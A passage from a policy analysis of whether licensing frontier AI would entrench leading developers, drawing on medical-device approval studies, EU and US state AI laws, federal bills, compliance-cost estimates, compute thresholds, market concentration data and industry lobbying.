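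The novelty of the technology explained little of this gap. Reviews became shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines, and an earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* estimated that they were about 40 percent shorter for later entrants when the agency had set out what an application should contain. Some of a pioneer's delay therefore comes from the regulator learning how to assess the product, and its rivals benefit from what the regulator learns. If the leading developers were the first to apply for AI licences, a similar process could help the companies trying to catch up.

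However, the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports Stern's finding that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. This is consistent with the long wait for approval deterring small firms, though they may also lack the money to develop a new kind of device.

Evidence from Europe is more limited. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until 2026, the claim that delays under the EU's device rules reduce innovation rested largely on manufacturers' self-reports.

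### When approval enlarges a market

A credible test can increase demand for the products that pass it. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) studied coronary stents, the mesh tubes that doctors insert into narrowed arteries, between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was both safe and effective, which often meant a large clinical trial, while private bodies in the EU certified only safety. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached the United States arrived ten months later than in the EU. The loss of variety was less serious than it appears, because the 81 percent of European stents that never entered the US market accounted for only 23 percent of stent use in Europe.

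Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers tested them for the FDA. During those trials, European use of these stents increased and became less erratic, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Use of stents that were not in US trials showed neither change. Using a model of the market, Grennan and Town estimated that longer trials would raise the combined benefit to buyers and sellers in the EU by 5 to 8 percent. They could not distinguish the US policy from the best possible one.

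This is good evidence that testing can be worth the loss of variety, but it doesn't show that testing helps small firms, which would have to pay for the trial. The buyers in this market were also specialists who followed the research closely. An AI licence would have the same effect only if customers learned something from its tests that they could not learn by trying the model.

### The conditions behind drug approval

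In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what makes drug approval possible and how much of it applies to frontier AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, so regulators can combine results from thousands of patients. Companies that build on an AI model can retrain it or connect it to other software, and either change may alter its risks. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability from trials. AI regulators lack established indicators of catastrophic risk, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important obstacle to approving AI models in a similar way.

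Whether regulators have a standard test affects competition as well as safety. A newcomer can plan for a standard test because it knows what to measure and roughly what result it needs. Without one, it has to persuade officials who are more familiar with its larger rivals. Stern's results suggest that publishing the requirements would reduce this disadvantage.

Enforcement is the other main obstacle. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve clinics, funding bodies and outside scientists, but an AI developer can test a model privately. Thieves could also copy an unapproved model, whereas an abandoned drug usually poses little danger in storage. Even drug regulators struggle to enforce some requirements. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

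Other features of drug approval apply better to AI. A drug company expects to need approval for future products, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, and a developer that regularly releases new models would have the same incentive. Companies that supply computing power may be able to detect large training runs. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, and they think the cost of training could make AI such an industry. If approval does work best there, an association between approval and concentration wouldn't establish that approval caused the concentration, because governments may find approval workable mainly where few firms already operate.

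### Applying the results to frontier AI

The percentages from these studies do not transfer directly to an industry with a handful of leading firms. A 47 percent fall in entry meant more than 90,000 fewer apps a quarter. If two new companies would otherwise reach the AI frontier in a decade, the same percentage fall would eliminate about one of them. No statistical study could reliably detect that loss, though one more competitor might matter a great deal to customers.

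Even at the $75 million average for a Class III device, approval would add only 7.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, so the risk of refusal could matter more than the direct expense. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of being refused a release licence after spending $1 billion, its expected loss is $100 million, more than the cost of approval. Investors would demand compensation for that risk and would probably consider it higher for a company that had never held a licence. Approval before training would reduce the problem.

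Delay is likely to do more harm in AI than in medical devices. According to the Smith School of Business, the pioneer's additional 7.2 months used up 16 to 21 percent of the time its device could expect to have the market to itself, which implies a total of about three to four years. A model that stayed competitive for only nine months would lose 80 percent of its useful life to the same delay. Followers could also benefit less from published guidelines in AI, since guidelines written for one generation of models may not suit the next.

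Thresholds weaken the comparison with apps most of all, because the GDPR applied even to an individual developer with one small app, whereas a compute threshold would exempt small AI developers. They could continue to experiment, and could still produce the kind of unpredictable successes that the GDPR seems to have prevented. The burden would fall on companies growing towards the frontier, for which the device makers Rogers studied are a better comparison than app developers. Exempt developers could still lose business to licensed rivals if buyers treated a licence as a sign of safety, as websites may have treated Google's size after the GDPR.

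## Which developers AI laws cover and what compliance costs

The EU, California and New York do not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. Their AI laws mainly require disclosure and safety planning, so any barrier they create comes from the cost of complying. As of December 2026, three bills before the US Congress would go further, and one would create a licence.

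### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

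California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

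New York's RAISE Act originally used different definitions from California's law, but amendments in 2026 made the two laws similar. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to file an ownership statement with a new state office. This is a form of registration, but the statement concerns the company, not the safety of its models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
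|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | Heavier duties above $500 million | Heavier duties above $500 million |
| Main duties | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security | Public reports; safety plans for large developers | Public reports; safety plans and ownership filing for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
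| Approval before release | No | No | No |

After the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up over many small ones.

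### How many developers the laws reach

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so any count of the developers covered relies on outside estimates. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including some from Mistral, a French company much smaller than the American leaders. Many of the models came from the same few firms, so a reasonable guess is that the threshold now covers 10 to 20 developers.

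The state laws cover fewer developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier laboratories at "roughly five". That is also a fair estimate of how many companies face the heavier duties in California and will face them in New York. The number could be a little higher, because a large technology company can train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without leading the field. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at several times 10^26 FLOP, so claims that no model has passed that threshold are out of date.

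These numbers will grow if the thresholds stay where they are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The forecast counts models, but the burden on entrants depends on the number of firms. Five existing companies could add 30 large models a year by releasing six each, with no new entrants.

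### The bills before Congress

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act gave no agency the power to block a model's release. By December, all three leading bills would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter Transformer. Each bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models.

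The FRONTIER Act grew out of the 269-page June draft and was introduced on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its requirements, which include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, vary with the size of the developer. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covered only a "handful of companies". The June draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas California and New York put at least light duties on any developer above the compute threshold.

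The bill's treatment of state law has changed since the summer. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision instead set a federal minimum that states may exceed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That protects stronger state rules, but a start-up may have to meet several sets of requirements, and the cost of tracking them is largely fixed.

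Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "a full-on licensing regime" because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER bill is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organizations to examine models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the sponsors, emphasizes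 a narrower power, "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Whether the bill works as a licence in practice will depend on whether developers must wait for the government's decision before going ahead.

The number of evaluators matters for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that government evaluations under the framework it studied would be only as effective as the evaluators' capacity allowed. That framework lets a developer proceed once the deadline passes, so a staff shortage weakens the safety check, whereas under MONITOR's approval rule it would delay developers. The institute also suggested that with about five laboratories to test, the government might work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

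SAFE could affect competition in a way the other two bills do not. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the regulator require companies to set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. If only the most advanced developers had to slow down, others could catch up, but a uniform limit on computing power would stop a well-funded follower from overtaking the leader by spending more. Most of SAFE's provisions would take 18 months to start, so the market could change a lot before either effect appeared.

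### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern other AI rules. The best known comes from a study for the European Commission on its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which at that stage dealt mainly with "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The researchers listed the tasks each requirement involved, estimated the hours and multiplied them by the cost of labour. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A company without a quality management system would pay up to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

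The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, combined those last two figures to warn that a small company could pay about €400,000 to offer one high-risk system. The researchers objected that many companies already had a quality system and would not need to build one. Both sides were arguing about rules for ordinary business software, and their figures exclude the specialist tests a frontier model needs.

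The €400,000 figure can still be compared with the cost of training. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed, achieves 40 percent of that in practice and costs €2 an hour to rent. It completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs €14 million. The ratio of compliance to training cost is then

€400,000 / €14 million ≈ 2.9%.

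Training at 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much as at 10^25, so compliance falls to about 0.3 percent of the training cost. Frontier duties probably cost more than €400,000, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires scarce experts. If they cost €4 million, compliance would equal 29 percent of the training cost at the EU's threshold and 2.9 percent at the American one. The EU's rules could therefore be a significant expense for a small developer just above 10^25 FLOP, while SB 53's reporting duties would seldom determine whether a developer can afford to build a frontier model. Including salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the finished model would lower these percentages. The comparison also excludes losses from delay or refusal under an actual licensing system.

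### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold assumes that more computation means more ability. Caputo (2025) explains that this suited regulators when companies improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because governments could track the chips and energy involved and roughly predict what the next model would do. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted its rules. Since then, developers have relied much more on later training for reasoning, on data that other models generate, and on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Legal definitions often don't count the computation these methods use.

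Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models can fall below a fixed threshold much sooner than the earlier example of image classifiers suggested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, training a model to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

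The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining results in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had usually been too high. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many used far less.

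Anthropic published a compliance plan for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently treated itself as covered. But the law requires a report on a new model only if training that model took more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the year's Claude models would fall below that threshold. If California had required a licence at the same threshold, Anthropic could have released those models without one. A competitor with less efficient methods might have needed a licence for a weaker model. A threshold can therefore exempt a leading firm because of its technical advantage, though critics of licensing usually worry that it will burden small firms.

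### Smaller firms above the threshold

Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, since it lets smaller companies afford a training run above a fixed threshold. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the €139 million cost of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example falls to about €35 million in five years and €9 million in ten. A rule written for the richest companies would then apply to medium-sized ones, whose models might be far from the frontier.

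The think tank CNAS projected that better algorithms and hardware would together cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. It expected an oligopoly at the frontier, with less advanced abilities spreading rapidly. A fixed threshold is poorly suited to this, because a company can have a dangerous model without crossing it, or cross it with a model that dozens of others have already surpassed.

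*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed it would submit a notification and then have the model evaluated, and the results would determine any further requirements. This would make the burden much lighter for a company whose ordinary model crosses the threshold, since it would only have to complete those two steps. It would do little about risky models below the threshold, because they would never be evaluated.

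### Revenue tests and updating clauses

A revenue test protects small companies. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a very large model must still report on it but avoids the more expensive planning duties until its revenue passes $500 million. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The June federal draft, with its $50 million revenue minimum, would not have counted a company like that as a frontier developer. A test based on spending or investment would cover it, but would also discourage investors from funding new rivals to the leaders.

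AI laws can include clauses for updating their thresholds as the technology changes. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament, and can classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's approach is quicker, while California's gives companies more warning and leaves officials less discretion to favour one firm over another.

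Neither approach removes the conflict between sparing small firms and covering efficient models. Kumar and Manning tested a relative threshold that covers every model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest to date. It would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so it would not gradually extend to the whole industry. But it would exempt a model merely because another company had trained a much larger one, even if the smaller model was just as dangerous.

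Laws could instead judge developers by how well their models perform. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss reflects gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but not gains from the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems. A regulator would also have to make every developer measure loss on the same text, or the figures would not be comparable.

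### Duties that wait for automation

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier expect AI systems to cheaply perform many compliance tasks, such as drafting reports and checking records against a rule. Legislators could therefore act early by passing a law whose duties begin only when AI can largely automate compliance with it. This would lower the fixed cost of compliance for small firms.

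Using AI to automate compliance suits disclosure rules better than licensing. Current models can draft much of the paperwork that SB 53 requires, but saving money on paperwork does not compensate a developer for a refused release. Automation also would not shorten the wait for approval unless the regulator automated its reviews too. Applications might even become longer once they cost almost nothing to write. Small developers could also buy compliance tools from the leading AI companies, which would earn money from their competitors' regulatory duties and might see confidential details of those competitors' models.

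Timing is a more serious problem for a law meant to prevent catastrophe. A model might help someone make a weapon before any system could reliably automate the tests for that danger, and so before the law applied. Someone would also have to decide when automation was good enough, and companies that disliked the duties would have a reason to say it wasn't. A legislature could set a deadline for the duties to begin regardless, but if the tools were still inadequate, small firms would face the full cost that the delay was meant to spare them.

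## How concentrated frontier AI is without licensing

Even without a licensing law, just a few companies build the best models, so critics can blame licensing only for any concentration it adds.

### Computing power, revenue and test scores

Computing power is the best-documented measure of concentration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading US developers used in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

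| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,200, the same as 4.5 firms of equal size would. The true figure is lower because the estimates leave out other developers, including Chinese ones. The estimates also combine training and research with inference (running finished models for customers). OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and everything else, so a company's share of training could differ a good deal from its share in the table.

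Revenue shares are harder to estimate, because Google, Meta and SpaceX earn most of their money from other businesses. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. A dominant firm would normally make large profits, but the loss doesn't rule out a strong market position, because a fast-growing firm can have one and spend more than it earns.

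Closed models, which only their developers can run or license out, score highest on capability tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a related index in early December with 368 points, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

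### How far the followers trail

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. A Claude model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

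Epoch AI, using a different index, found that open-weight models lagged the leaders by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in October 2025. Open-weight developers were therefore keeping pace with the leaders but not catching up. They trail by more in hacking skills, which are among the abilities that licensing proposals aim to control. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these figures compare released models, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies have not released.

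A few months' delay matters less to customers if the cheaper model can do the job, so a leader can charge high prices only for work that cheaper models do badly. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader at 60 percent of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, but say nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work.

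### Why so few companies reach the frontier

Chips and data centres cost more than most companies can raise. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing, according to Rijo. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power and rent from cloud companies. But Epoch AI also found that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than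 the frontier developers. A newcomer with enough money might outbid some of those users, which suggests that newcomers are limited more by capital than by the number of chips.

Many developers get that capital from their suppliers. Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion on paper, about a fifth of an assumed $380 billion valuation. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its own customers. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google while developing rival models. These ties make developers dependent on companies that could favour their own products, but supplier investment has also funded some of the competition. Anthropic would have found it much harder to challenge Google without a cloud company's money and chips.

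Skilled staff are also scarce, and a developer can't simply buy more of them as it can chips. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those in the railway industry could reduce the number of firms further by letting dominant companies absorb their rivals. None of these causes depends on regulation, so repealing a licensing requirement would not remove them.

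### The dispute over natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, and two firms would divide that quantity into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a market that tends to concentrate, because training a model is expensive but answering each additional question is cheap. They also expect popular products to collect more user data, which would improve the model and attract still more users. If they are right, the industry will concentrate with or without licensing.

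In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply by pointing to three structural features of the industry. The first is that following the leader is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given ability halves every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computation, so a developer can save a great deal by accepting a slightly weaker model. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train and far outperformed GPT-4, which cost over $100 million. They argue that if the cost of laying track had fallen as quickly in the nineteenth century, later railways could soon have undercut the first.

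Efficiency gains alone would not save a follower much computation at today's lags. If the computation needed to reach a given score halves every eight months, a developer that matches the leader's score four months late needs 29 percent less than the leader did. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, as in another estimate, it needs 45 percent less.

The savings in this year's data are much larger. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 after roughly 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10^24, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months using about an eleventh of the computation. At the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier for compliance costs, training Kimi K2.5 would cost about €8 million and training GPT-5 about €92 million.

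The comparison has weaknesses. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the leaders may have used computation wastefully. Grok 4, for example, scored only 147.4 despite using an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training costs also exclude failed experiments and salaries. Goldstein and Salib answer that the leaders' published costs exclude these too, and that later developers can copy a method once someone has found it. But Kimi K2.5 still scored more than five points below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the month before. The data support the claim that a developer can follow the leaders cheaply, but provide little evidence about the cost of taking the lead.

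Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small relative to sales. They compare a $1 billion training run with the $13 billion in revenue that they expected OpenAI to earn in 2025. Anthropic's computing commitments make this argument less certain. Much of that computing will serve customers, so its cost would normally rise and fall with sales. But if the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay even when demand is weak, that cost becomes fixed.

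The second feature is a change in how models improve. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers build those environments, so Goldstein and Salib consider user data nearly irrelevant. This year's rankings fit their view. OpenAI serves around a billion people, yet an Anthropic model led Raschka's index in December. Revenue from a large customer base could still help a company stay ahead by paying for more computing power.

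Third, Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power may be useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, showed that innovation is strongest when firms face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. Goldstein and Salib think that about four frontier firms, with followers close behind, may be near the best balance. The lead has changed hands among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. But no comparable AI industry has two leaders or ten, so the data can't show that four is the right number. The argument also addresses only prices and innovation, and a market that serves customers well could still give its leaders too much political influence.

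The two sides disagree less about hardware. Goldstein and Salib limit their case to AI models and accept that the chip and cloud service markets look substantially more concentrated.

### When a licence would matter most

The effect of a licence depends on which kind of market AI becomes. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Combining these scenarios with the economics of fixed costs gives a rough idea of how licensing would affect entry in each.

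| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Likely effect of a licence on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Large, and possibly the main barrier |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Large for any specialist developers it covers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Small next to the cost of infrastructure |
| Big AI | No | High | Small, unless the regulator refuses or delays approval |

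In Generic AI, training becomes cheap and many companies catch up with the frontier, much as manufacturers copy a drug once its patent expires. Competition would also reduce profit margins. A company with a 20 percent margin needs $150 million in revenue to cover a $30 million licence, but it would need $3 billion at a 1 percent margin, which Goldstein and Salib liken to the margin of US grocery stores. A licence that seems affordable today could then exclude nearly every small developer.

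In the Big AI scenario, each generation of models needs more computing power, data and money than the last. A $30 million licence would add 0.06 percent to a $50 billion computing budget, but refusing one company a licence could remove a fifth of the leading developers. Gahntz argues that only this scenario justifies the valuations of the frontier companies, so their investors are betting on the scenario where a licence's cost matters least. He also expects chip and computing providers to win in all four scenarios, and a licence for model developers would not change that.

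The 2026 market resembles Big AI at the frontier and has some features of Generic AI a few months behind it. The effect of licensing therefore depends largely on whether the rule covers the followers or exempts them through a threshold. Suppose followers trail by four months and a review takes nine. If the leaders' models are already on sale and only new applicants must wait, the lag grows to 13 months, and the leaders can charge high prices for longer. If only the leaders need approval, followers could reach the market five months before the leaders, provided they can make progress without access to the leaders' latest models. If everyone must wait, the lag stays at four months.

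Market data, including the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, leave out companies that never started, so they can't show how many entrants a licence would deter. If five companies led the field both before and after a licensing law, the law might have had no effect, or it might have kept out a sixth.

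## What companies and their critics have lobbied for

Stigler's theory of capture implies that the leading AI companies will ask the government to control entry, while the theory of corrosive capture implies that they will try to weaken or prevent rules. Their endorsements, donations and comments to regulators give some evidence of which they do, though private meetings are less well documented.

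### How industry reaches policymakers

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over the information officials receive. Seven described officials deferring to prestigious companies, and seven described influence over the media. These counts measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a rule.

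In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from federal agencies. They found little support for this idea. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies' comments did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

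However, trade associations often represent the same companies, and they cited legal sources at about three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave the detailed argument to them. Tran and colleagues also found that 38 organizations made more than half of all self-citations, but only ten of the 38 were companies, and 13 were civil society groups.

The study does not measure influence, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. Its business category includes every kind of company that commented, so its results are weak evidence about the few frontier developers. Companies also have a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, none of which require citations.

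### From licensing to disclosure

Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency is the best evidence for Stigler's prediction, since OpenAI then led the market. But a year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an actual bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was still behind the leaders.

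Three of the leading companies opposed SB 1047, even though it might have protected them from new competitors. But the bill also exposed them to lawsuits, so their opposition may show only that they feared the lawsuits more than they valued the protection. OpenAI also said it preferred federal rules, which is hard to test while Congress passes none.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, while OpenAI urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The two companies disagreed again over a Massachusetts bill in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic backed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. A company would prefer the more expensive version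 if it wanted to burden its rivals, but also if it feared a catastrophe. OpenAI's choice is consistent with corrosive capture, but also with an honest belief that the tests weren't worth their cost.

Political spending has mostly favoured lighter rules. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety regulation and which Fortune described as directly opposing committees backed by OpenAI's investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. These donations don't show what the donors said to politicians, but most of the money went to groups that resist the kind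 of rules critics say the leading companies want. Ball observes that large technology companies have often turned existing regulations to their advantage instead.

### The letter on open-weight models

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models in performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions over distillation, which officials called theft, and a ban on US companies using Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia with organizing it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

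The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They argued that open weights increase competition, let customers avoid depending on one supplier, and allow many researchers to find flaws. They conceded that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

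None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The letter also suited their businesses, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models and many of the software companies build products on them. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, after their absence attracted attention. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories.

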